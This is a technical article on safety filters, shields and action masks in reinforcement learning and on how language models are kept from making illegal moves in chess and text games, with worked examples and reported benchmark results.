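The ray mask made training on the pendulum 7.5 to 10 times slower than no correction, while projection made it about 5 times slower. The mask needs the centre of the valid set, and finding it takes another optimisation at every step.

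### Getting the valid set from a language model or a simulator

All these masks require that someone can compute the valid set. *CAMEL* (2025) addresses tasks where prior knowledge only suggests that some actions are poor. A policy from a language model suggests an action for the current state, and the mask allows only actions within a margin of it. If the suggestion is 0.3 and the margin is 0.2, the agent chooses a value from 0.1 to 0.5. The suggestion may be wrong, so the mask can guide exploration but can't guarantee safety. For the same reason, the program switches the mask on and off at random during training, so that the agent also learns about actions outside that range.

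*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator to find the valid set for a robot arm. The program tries 1,024 random positions near the arm's current one, checks which would cause a collision, and cuts those regions away with flat planes. It repeats this up to 12 times, stopping once a statistical test gives 99.5 percent confidence that collisions make up at most 2 percent of what remains. A ray mask then shortens the arm's movement to fit within the remaining set. The mask is centred on the arm's current position, so it never changes the direction of a movement.

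Here, too, the mask changes valid actions. In one set-up, each joint could move by at most 0.015 per step. If the free region ends at 0.009 in the chosen direction, the mask shortens every step in that direction by 40 percent, so the arm slows down near obstacles. For example, a safe step of 0.005 becomes 0.003.

Beaudin and colleagues added the mask to policies trained without it. In a simulated task of moving a can between cluttered bins, the original policy succeeded in 73 percent of episodes but was in collision for 31 percent of time steps. With the mask, it succeeded in 66 percent and was in collision for at most 0.04 percent of the time. An earlier safeguard, which intervened only when a planned movement would cause a collision, reduced success to 53 percent, although it intervened less than half as often as the mask.

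Part of the mask's advantage comes from its fallback. When the statistical test fails, the arm moves towards the middle of the region it has found. When Beaudin and colleagues made it stop instead, the success rate fell to 44 percent because the arm got stuck beside obstacles.

On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the policy hit the obstacle in all 25 runs without the mask and in none of the 25 with it. With the mask, success fell from 52 to 44 percent, a difference too small to judge from so few runs, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. In the remaining failures, the policy kept pushing towards the obstacle while the fallback pushed the arm away.

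The 2 percent limit applies to a random point in the free region, but a trained policy moves the arm to particular places, often close to objects. The measured collision rate was far below 2 percent, but it comes from only a few tasks and isn't guaranteed. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still while the arm moves, so it doesn't yet protect a person who reaches into the workspace.

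## Pac-Man and Safety Gymnasium: filters that look ahead

Some actions stay within the limits but make a later violation unavoidable. A driver who enters a bend much too fast is still on the road for a moment, but no steering or braking can keep the car there. A constraint function has to check further ahead than the next step to catch such actions.

### A legal step into a dead end

Suppose a ball rolls along a track and must not go past position 10. It is at position 5 with a velocity of 3. At each step, the agent can raise or lower the velocity by 1 or leave it unchanged, and the ball then moves by the new velocity.

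Coasting takes the ball to 8, so a filter that checks only the next step accepts it. The agent's best move is then to brake to a velocity of 2, which takes the ball to exactly 10. The next velocity can only be 1, 2 or 3, and all three take the ball past the limit. If the agent had braked at once, the ball would have moved to 7, then to 8, and stopped there.

When the ball is at position 10 with a velocity of 2, a mask that checks one step ahead allows no actions. μRTS handles empty masks with a "do nothing" action, but that doesn't help here because the ball would still roll to 12. The brick planner's tree search also reached dead ends, but a robot with no valid placement can stop building.

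Looking a fixed number of steps ahead helps only up to a certain speed. If the ball is at position 1 with a velocity of 5, full braking takes it to 5, 8, 10 and then 11. A three-step check misses the violation at 11 because it happens on the fourth step.

### The maximal safe set

A program can find all the dead ends by working backwards. It starts with every combination of position and velocity within the limit. It then removes the states where every action breaks the limit, such as position 10 with a velocity of 2. Next, it removes the states where every action either breaks the limit or leads to a removed state, such as position 8 with a velocity of 3. It repeats this step until a round removes no more states.

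The remaining states form the maximal safe set, which is the largest set of permitted states in which the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it in the set.

For the ball, there is a simple formula. Under full braking from velocity v, the ball travels another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. A state with position x is therefore in the set if x + v(v − 1)/2 is at most 10:

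| Position | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe velocity | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An action is valid if it leads to a state in the set. At position 5 with a velocity of 3, only braking is valid, since coasting leads to position 8 at velocity 3, and 8 + 3 = 11. If the agent starts inside the set, its mask is never empty, because the program has already removed every state without a valid action.

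### Shields: solving the game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such sets from a finite model and a formal rule. The model describes only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. The rule is written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program combines the two into a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows, and the system wins if it never breaks the rule. Solving the game gives the states from which the system can always win, and the shield allows only actions certain to lead to one of these states.

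The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Nobody has modelled how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this.

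The game has 602 states: 100 water levels times six cases for the valve's position and how recently it changed, plus two end states. The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The 93-litre limit follows from solving the game and isn't written into the rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. This makes the shield as permissive as the model allows. But the guarantee depends on the model. If water flowed in at 3 litres a second, faster than the model assumes, the tank could overflow even though the shield was working as designed.

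### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can mask unsafe actions or replace them after the agent has chosen. Replacement also works with a policy that can't be retrained.

To give the agent more influence over the replacement, Alshiekh and colleagues let it rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. For each action the shield rejects, the agent can record either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. The shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because an agent that records the replacement's reward never learns to avoid unsafe actions, and one that records a penalty still might not learn to avoid all of them.

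They tested these options in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Agents that submitted one action or received penalties learned a longer one.

Ordinary learning algorithms still converge behind a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds only if the shield chooses replacement actions consistently and the agent can see the shield's internal state. In the water tank, for example, the same command at the same water level can have different effects depending on how long the valve has been open.

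### Pac-Man with one ghost and with four

In the version published in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues added a test based on Pac-Man. The agent had to visit every cell of an 18 × 5 maze without running into a ghost. The program built the shield in less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. An agent that can't be caught can probably clear a small maze by wandering, so this result is stronger evidence about the shield than about what the agent learned.

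In their other tests, a simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned to run the water tank sooner than unshielded ones. In the submarine game Seaquest, which appears only in the 2017 version, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

A shield of this kind guards against the worst move each ghost could make. With several ghosts, there may be no action that is safe against every combination of moves, even if the dangerous combinations are very unlikely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) estimates how likely each ghost is to move in each direction, based on its behaviour in smaller mazes. It uses these estimates to calculate, for each of Pac-Man's actions, the lowest achievable probability of being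 caught afterwards. The shield compares this risk with that of the safest action, and with a strictness of δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky.

The full game for a large maze has about 10^50 states. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, reduces this to about 10^12. Even then, the program looks only ten steps ahead. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes:

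| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With four ghosts, the shield helped Pac-Man survive long enough to collect many more dots, but he never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts can surround Pac-Man before a ten-step horizon reveals the danger. The three-step check had the same problem with the fast ball. They didn't extend the horizon, because errors in the ghost model build up over time, and in the long run the calculated chance of being caught is often 100 percent whatever Pac-Man does.

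### Small risks that add up

A shield that limits the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that makes two choices in a row. Each time, it can take a safe action or one with a 10 percent chance of failure. After both choices, it faces another 10 percent risk that it can't avoid, so the lowest possible total risk is 10 percent. One risky action raises the total to 19 percent, which is less than double the minimum, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it both times. An agent that takes both risks fails 27 percent of the time. With 20 such choices, an agent that took every risk would fail 89 percent of the time.

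They also prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, and the agent's probability of dying must not exceed 50 percent. A policy may use the fatal door in either room but not in both, because the agent would then always die. When the agent reaches for the fatal door in the first room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. Blocking the door could therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing the fatal doors in both rooms would let a policy exceed the limit. The conflict disappears only when the permitted risk is zero, because the fatal doors are then always forbidden.

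In practice, Heck and colleagues use a shield that picks one of the possible compromises, such as allowing the fatal door only in the first room. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent attempted, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In their tests, this shield was much more permissive than the other safe shields, but it may need records of a great many attempts. It also can't update in the middle of an episode, because it could then allow the fatal door in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent would always die.

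Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the conflict by having the agent commit in advance. The agent carries a risk budget as part of its state. With each action, it also chooses the budget it would have in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, can't exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than its unavoidable risk. In the coin example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. It could then use the fatal door in the first room but not in the second.

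They prove that this keeps the total risk within the limit, and that the best policy under the shield comes as close as desired to the best policy that respects the limit. In their version of Pac-Man, with a 15 × 19 maze, one ghost and a 1 percent risk limit, the program had to analyse more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training in every task and earned more reward than two methods based on constrained MDPs. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but the delay was much longer in two tasks where the direct route was too risky and the agent had to find a detour.

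### Shields without a complete model

These guarantees require the true probabilities, which designers often don't have. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate them while the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimates. Designers must then decide when to recompute the shield and how much risk to accept while the estimates are still poor.

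Other methods learn the risk directly. *ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget and a learned critic, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is, and its theory focuses on environments without randomness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that judges safety only one or a few steps ahead. It trains a critic on that method's one-step signals to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer without reducing task performance.

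### Three ways to find a safe set

A robot or a car moves through a continuous range of states, so a designer can't list them all in a game. Safety filters for such systems mostly use one of three methods.

A control barrier function is positive inside a safe set that the designer already knows and falls to zero at its edge. At each step, the filter finds the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps this function from falling too quickly, so the system slows down as it approaches the edge.

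A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup plan, such as full braking, and accepts the action if the plan reaches a known safe state without a violation. It doesn't need to compute the whole safe set, but it may reject a safe action if the backup plan is poor or the simulation is too short.

Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure states to find the maximal safe set, as in the ball example. The exact calculation becomes impractical with more than about six continuous state variables, so for larger systems, a neural network approximates the result.

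### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh et al. (2025) ask whether an agent that trains behind a safety filter ends up with a worse policy. They define a perfect filter as a function F(s, a) that leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with one that is certain to keep the system in the maximal safe set. The filtered MDP is the environment with this filter included, so when the agent proposes action a in state s, the environment carries out F(s, a) and returns the resulting reward and next state.

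Their theorem has three parts. The first is that the agent never fails, during or after training, because it starts in the maximal safe set and the filter allows only actions that keep it there.

Second, learning still converges. The filter never changes, so the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP with bounded rewards. Any algorithm that converges on all such MDPs also converges on this one, as long as its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.

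The third part is that the result is as good as the best policy that never fails. The proof compares two Bellman equations, one for an agent that proposes any action and has it filtered, and one for an agent that chooses only from safe actions:

max over all a of [ r(s, F(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ] = max over safe b of [ r(s, b) + γ · E V(s′) ]

The two sides are equal because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable values are the same too.

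For example, suppose the ball is at position 4 with a velocity of 3, where speeding up is unsafe, coasting is worth 5 and braking is worth 3. If the filter replaces speeding up with braking, the agent's three options are worth 3, 5 and 3. If it removes speeding up instead, the two remaining options are worth 5 and 3. The maximum is 5 in both cases, just as removing "up" at the top of the Pong field left the maximum unchanged. It would also be 5 if the filter replaced speeding up with coasting, so the choice of replacement doesn't affect the best result.

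The theorem also shows that if a policy's value is within ε of the best value in the filtered MDP, the policy and filter together are within ε of the value of the best safe policy. The policy still needs the filter after training, since it may have learned to propose unsafe actions and rely on the filter to replace them.

The filter doesn't reduce the reward compared with the best safe policy, but an unfiltered agent will score higher if arriving early earns more and crashing carries no penalty. From rest at position 0, the ball can reach position 10 in four steps if it doesn't have to stop there, but it needs six if it does.

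Oh and colleagues present the theorem as the first proof that filtering doesn't limit long-run performance. For finite models, earlier work on shields had already implied much of this result by showing that a shield blocks no action unnecessarily and that learning converges with the shield in place. The new theorem states the consequence for performance explicitly and covers continuous states, but it applies only where the permitted risk is zero. If every step had a tiny chance of pushing the ball past the limit, the maximal safe set would be empty and there would be no perfect filter.

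### Safety Gymnasium: a car between walls and pillars

They tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting any of the four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

Two filters used a fallback policy trained to keep the car safe. The value filter relied on a network's estimate of whether the situation was still safe. The rollout filter, a predictive filter, simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car came almost to a stop without a violation.

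The filtered agents used SAC. The baselines were unfiltered SAC, where a violation ended the episode, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a constrained-MDP method. Each method had five training runs, each lasting 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations, Goal | Return, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | About equal to SAC | None | Highest |
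| Value filter | Fewer than SAC and CPO | About equal to SAC | Fewer than SAC and CPO | About equal to SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most | High | Most | Below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Close to nothing |

With more training, CPO caught up in Goal, and in Circle it reached the level of SAC. The theorem shows only that the rollout filter does no harm in the long run, so it doesn't explain why the filter did better than SAC in Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed pushes the car towards the wall, so an unfiltered agent wastes more of its training on crashes. In Goal, the direct route is often safe, and the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

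The zero excludes the training of the fallback policy, which took 2 million steps, or 20 times the budget for Goal. The fallback policy presumably had to crash many times to learn what to avoid. One filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, so this training doesn't have to be repeated for each task, but the crashes would still matter on a real car.

Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout filter can reject a safe action if the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time, and the value filter can both reject safe actions and allow unsafe ones. Oh and colleagues also chose the value filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which makes its results look better than they should. The experiments show that good approximations can work well in two tasks, which is useful because nobody could compute a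 perfect filter for a car with 40 or more sensor readings.

### When filters do hurt learning

The theorem contradicts a common view among researchers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) found that projecting actions onto a safe set generally disrupts Q-learning, although a simple alternative avoids the problem. Other researchers had reported that filters made agents behave badly or limited what they could achieve. Some of these complaints are compatible with the theorem.

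The theorem doesn't address the complaint that real filters are too cautious, because it assumes a filter that blocks nothing unnecessarily. Suppose a designer keeps the ball safe by capping its velocity at 1. The states this allows form a valid safe set, since the ball can always stop in time, but the set is smaller than the maximal one. The ball then needs ten steps to get from 0 to 10 instead of six. If arriving earns 1 point and γ is 0.9, the best achievable value falls from 0.59 to 0.39, however long the agent trains.

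Another complaint is that agents keep attempting actions the filter blocks. Suppose the agent always tries to speed up and earns a point for every step that ends at position 10. The filter replaces each unsafe attempt with braking. When the ball is at rest at position 10, the agent tries to speed up, the filter lowers the velocity to −1, and the ball rolls back to 9. The ball then returns to 10 and the cycle repeats. Because of this back-and-forth, which engineers call chattering, the agent earns a point on only half of its steps.

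The theorem applies here if the agent trains with the filter on. The agent can then learn that coasting at position 10 earns a point every time, while trying to speed up doesn't. A policy trained without the filter has no chance to learn this, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, and the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues studied can slow it down. In principle, the penalties that counter aliasing don't change the best policy with a perfect filter, because the agent can avoid them by proposing the safe action itself. Limited training therefore probably explains the longer paths that penalized agents found in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid.

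The theorem assumes the model is correct, and the most serious problem arises when it isn't. At position 7 with a velocity of 3, the ball is at the edge of the maximal safe set and has to brake. If the brakes fail for a single step, it reaches position 10 still moving at 3 and can't stop in time. A filter that allowed for one such failure would limit the velocity at position 7 to 2. Protecting against model errors makes the safe set smaller, which brings back the drawback of a cautious filter.

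Oh and colleagues recommend training with the most permissive filter available. That makes sense in a simulator, where the model can be exact. On a real machine, the most permissive filter lets the agent enter states where a small model error does the most damage, so a safety margin is probably worth some lost performance.

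## Chess and text games: stopping language models from making illegal moves

The rules of chess are exact, so a short program can list every legal move in a position. AlphaZero had 4,672 outputs, one for each possible move, and used such a list to rule out the illegal ones. A language model has no separate output for each move. It writes its move as text, one token at a time, and can write anything, including a move by a captured piece or commentary with no move in it.

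Most chess experiments with language models use UCI notation, which gives a move as its starting square followed by its destination, so "g1f3" moves the piece on g1 to f3. A program can easily check whether a move written this way is legal. It can prompt the model again after an illegal move, or try to prevent illegal moves by listing the allowed moves in the prompt or by masking tokens.

### How often models break the rules

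In 2023, GPT-4 could not play a full game against the researcher Nicholas Carlini without making a few illegal moves. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in many more models, using an opponent that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, the model can ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It forfeits the game if it gives three invalid replies to the same request or uses up ten exchanges without moving.

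Forfeits ended 71.9 percent of games for ordinary models and 24.4 percent for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These averages cover 44 models and leave out another 35 that forfeited every game.

Many of the errors were formatting errors unrelated to chess. Per 1,000 moves, the models gave 123 replies that the program couldn't read as an action and made 75 illegal moves. They could ask for a list of legal moves, but they sometimes made illegal ones even after receiving it. Other tests have had similar formatting problems. After an audit in October 2026, Epoch AI revised its chess puzzle test to give models a tool for submitting a move and a reminder if they stop too early.

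Illegal moves also decided many games in the Kaggle Game Arena, where language models play each other. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's chess losses to illegal moves. Other models did better, and The Spectator noted that most games in the opening exhibition ended in checkmate, not disqualification. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports that two newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led the chess leaderboard by February 2026.

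According to the LLM Chess leaderboard, the reasoning models of 2025 mastered the instructions. OpenAI's o3, for example, never forfeited a game against the random player. But figures from July 2026 suggest that models still make illegal moves. These figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's Claude of one benchmark's results, so they deserve some caution. Each score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. These scores imply that GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5 percent of its games, and Claude Fable 5 in at most 23.6 percent.

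### Rejecting a move and asking again

The simplest remedy is to reject each illegal move and let the model try again. Suppose 7.5 percent of a model's moves are illegal, the average rate in *LLM CHESS*, and the first illegal move loses the game. The model has a 4 percent chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one. If it gets three attempts at each move and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through 40 moves rises to 98 percent.

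Real errors are not independent, because a model that has misread the board will probably misread it the same way next time. The error message can help correct the misreading. In *LLM CHESS*, the message after an illegal move includes the full position, which the model may not have requested before.

If the prompt stays the same, retrying until the model picks a legal move gives the same move probabilities as the masked softmax. For example, if a model picks one legal move 60 percent of the time, another 20 percent of the time and illegal moves otherwise, retrying raises the two legal moves to 75 and 25 percent. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the probability of a legal move. This average is 1.25 here, but it would be 100 for a model that picks a legal move only 1 percent of the time.

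### AutoHarness: a model writes the legality test

Reject-and-retry needs a program that can tell legal moves from illegal ones. Such programs exist for chess, but someone has to write one for each new game. Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash write these programs. They call the result a harness, a general term for the code that connects a language model to its task.

The researchers used 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games that includes chess, checkers, blackjack and sudoku. They left out nine games in which players write free text, such as Mafia, because these have no clear set of legal actions. They also deleted the lists of valid moves that some games display, since the code could have copied them.

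The model writes two functions. One proposes a random legal move for a given board, and the other tests whether a given move is legal. The program then improves them in rounds:

1. It runs the code in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping a run at the first illegal move or crash.
2. It collects up to five failures, together with the game's error messages.
3. Gemini rewrites the code. If the test had accepted the illegal move, both functions need repair. If the test had rejected it, the test was right, and only the proposing function needs repair.

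A rewrite can also make the code worse, so the program keeps every version in a tree and chooses which one to repair next. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each version from the range that is plausible given its results so far, and picks the version with the highest score. The program will usually repair a version with 90 percent legal moves, but it sometimes picks a less tested one with 70 percent. This helps when the leading version is based on a misunderstanding that small repairs can't fix.

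For the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used to compare players, this took an average of 14.5 rounds, and 19 games needed fewer than ten. Chess took the longest, at 64 rounds, followed by Othello at 62. Luck seems to play a large part, since two variants of chess took only 16 and 19 rounds.

### What the 100 percent covers

In new test runs of all 145 games, every move was legal, but the harness's own proposing function had generated those moves. In real play, the language model suggests the move, and the legality test has to judge moves that the code might never have proposed. Lou and colleagues report legality rates for 16 one-player games. With the harness, the rates ranged from 96.6 to 100 percent and were below 100 in seven games. This is a clear improvement on the same model's 68 to 100 percent without the harness, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that the harness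 prevents all illegal moves.

The test can also reject legal moves. The legality rate doesn't reveal this error, because it counts only the moves that the code plays. A chess test that wrongly ruled out castling could still score 100 percent while preventing the model from ever castling. Krasowski and colleagues accept this kind of error in a safety check, but in chess it can make the model lose the game.

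During play, the harness prompts the model for a move and checks whether it is legal. If the move fails the check, the harness prompts the model again with a warning that the move was illegal. Across 16 two-player games with 40 matches each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the harness won 56.3 percent of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2 percent. In the one-player games, where the maximum reward is 1, Flash with the harness averaged a reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the harness.

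Lou and colleagues also had the code choose the moves, with no language model during play. They scored each version of the code 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5·r otherwise, where r is the reward at the end of the game. Training took 89.4 rounds on average. The resulting programs averaged 0.870 in the one-player games and cost almost nothing to run. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.844. Running GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640 in total.

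The code's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from three puzzles. It scored 1.00 against 0.43 in peg jumping, 0.60 against 0.18 in the sliding-tile puzzle, and 0.91 against 0.75 in 2048. GPT-5.2 did better in five of the other games and tied in eight. It played each game only five times. Lou and colleagues did not try code-only players in two-player games, which usually require searching through the opponent's possible replies.

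### Listing the allowed moves in the prompt

A program can also tell the model in advance which moves are legal. In *LLM CHESS*, removing the option to request a list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player from 63 to 37 percent, and o4-mini's from 95 to 87 percent. (These figures come from the appendix, which keeps the board display the same. The main text reports that o4-mini improved without the list, but its comparison also changes the display.) *ChessBench* reports that a list raised an unspecified version of Claude Opus from 8 to 73 percent legal moves, which still left more than a quarter illegal.

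*VAM* (verbalized action masking) trains the model with prompts that give the position, all the legal moves and a separate list of allowed moves. If the model writes a move outside the allowed list, the attempt ends with a fixed penalty. Because the model can still write such a move, the method is closer to a penalty than to a mask, despite its name.

Its main purpose is to make the model try different moves. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of eight answers to the same prompt and computes the advantage of each answer from its reward:

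advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all eight answers contain the same move, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about which move is better. This happens often because language models tend to repeat their most probable answer.

To prevent this, the program removes moves from the allowed list once the model has tried them. Suppose five of the eight answers are e2e4 and three are d2d4, but a chess engine ranks g1f3 highest. The program deletes e2e4 and d2d4 from the list and samples eight more answers. It repeats this until the model finds the engine's best move or four rounds have passed, and it trains the model on the answers from every round. The shortened list forbids some legal moves, but the best move always stays on it. Because the list is part of the prompt, the model can learn that a missing move is unavailable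 for now without learning that it is a bad move in general.

The researchers trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 positions. The reward for a move was the engine's estimated chance of winning after it, plus half the chance of a draw. On 10,000 new puzzles, both models found the solution more often than the same models trained with ordinary GRPO and the same number of sampled answers. The smaller model with the shrinking list also beat the larger one without it.

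In full games against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish, the models trained with *VAM* also chose better moves than those trained with ordinary GRPO, measured by how much each move worsened the engine's evaluation of the position. Some of this advantage may come from the training positions. The *VAM* models trained on positions from their own games against the engine, while the published settings list no such opponent for ordinary GRPO. Among *VAM* models, training on games led to better full-game play, while training on the fixed dataset led to better puzzle results.

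### Masking tokens instead of moves

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an illegal move. Before each token, a checker works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and masks the rest. At the start of a chess move, for example, it allows only the squares of pieces that can move. Masking token by token gives moves different probabilities than masking whole moves would.

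Suppose White has moved the king's pawn to e4 and a knight to f3. The knight blocks the queen on d1 from reaching h5, and the queen's only legal move is to e2. Suppose also that each square is one token, and that the model starts its move with d1 80 percent of the time and with f1, the bishop's square, 20 percent of the time. After d1, it writes h5 with a probability of 95 percent and e2 with 5 percent. After f1, it always writes b5, which is legal.

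| Move | Model alone | Retry until legal | Token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen d1 to h5 (illegal) | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Queen d1 to e2 | 4% | 17% | 80% |
| Bishop f1 to b5 | 20% | 83% | 20% |

Without constraints, the model gives the bishop move five times the probability of the legal queen move. Retrying preserves this ratio, which *AdapTrack* (2025) defines as the correct result for constrained output. The token mask makes the queen move more likely instead. It allows d1 because one legal move starts there, and by the time it blocks h5, the model has already output d1, so only the legal queen move remains. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the general effect, in which the mask raises the probability of unlikely answers when most answers that start the same way are invalid.

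*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an even simpler example. A model writes five-digit strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, but a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. Of the 17 valid strings, 16 start with 1, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but a token mask gives it a probability of 1/2.

The correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete a valid answer. In the chess example, this gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for d1 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for f1, the same one-to-five ratio as before. A chess program could calculate this exactly, because a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves. A computer program or a long document has far too many valid continuations, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical.

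### Does token masking make answers worse?

Masking illegal moves can reduce a model's accuracy, although the evidence comes mostly from computer code and other structured text, not from games. One cause is that the model's tokens may not match the units of the rules. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a token may cover several of these units or only part of one. For example, a model might have learned "e2e4" as a single token, and a mask that allows only one square at a time would force it to spell the move in an unfamiliar way. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly reduce accuracy, and proposes a method that interferes with the model's choices as little as possible.

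The constraint also has to fit the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when the constraint fit, constrained decoding helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. A likely reason is that the larger model makes fewer mistakes for the mask to prevent.

Researchers have also tried to reduce this distortion. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) repeatedly resamples answers to bring their probabilities closer to the correct ones. *GrammarRL* keeps the mask on during training and rewards complete answers. The model trains under the same conditions it will later be used under, as with the masks in μRTS, and can learn to avoid openings that leave only poor continuations.

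For board games, rejecting an illegal move and letting the model retry is probably a better default than masking tokens. If the model's reasoning led to queen h5 and that move is illegal, a token mask may force a legal blunder such as queen e2, with no plan behind it. An error message lets the model reconsider. Token masks make more sense for long outputs, where one wrong character would otherwise mean starting again.

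### Legal moves and good moves

A model's score reflects both how well it plays and how reliably it follows the rules, because a forfeit counts as a loss. In *LLM CHESS*, a draw is worth half a win. Qwen2.5-Max never beat the random player, but it never forfeited, and it scored 48 percent by drawing 29 of 30 games. DeepSeek-R1 won 7 of its 31 games but forfeited 18, so it scored 32 percent.

In the 13 games it finished, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77 percent. Kolasani and colleagues combined it with models better at following instructions. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini suggested replies, and GPT-4.1 wrote the final one. This combination never forfeited and scored 62.9 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of DeepSeek-R1, the score rose from 41.9 to 78.9 percent. GPT-4.1 mini won no games when it filled both roles, so most of the improvement probably came from no longer forfeiting. The combination with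 DeepSeek-R1 still scored well below 77 percent, either because DeepSeek-R1 had tended to forfeit games that were going badly or because the other models sometimes replaced its good moves with worse ones.

In eight of the 16 one-player games in *AutoHarness*, at least 99 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's moves were already legal without the harness, and adding it raised the average reward by only 0.01. In the other eight, it raised the average reward by 0.13. Two thirds of the total gain came from peg jumping and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, the two games where the model had made the most illegal moves. The harness therefore seems to help almost entirely by preventing illegal moves. Results from single games are less informative, since the reward in one light-switching puzzle rose by 0.11 even though every move had already been legal.

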